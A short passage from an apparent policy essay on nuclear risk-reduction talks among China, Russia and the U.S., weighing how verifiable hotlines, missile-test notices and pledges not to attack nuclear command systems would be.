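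The result seems closer to the second hope. In December, the headline of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) announced talks on reducing risk, which usually means measures such as crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. Such measures leave arsenals at their present size, but some are easy to check, because satellites can detect a long-range missile test that a country did not announce. A promise not to attack one another's nuclear command systems would address one of the main dangers from AI, but a violation could stay hidden until the system failed.
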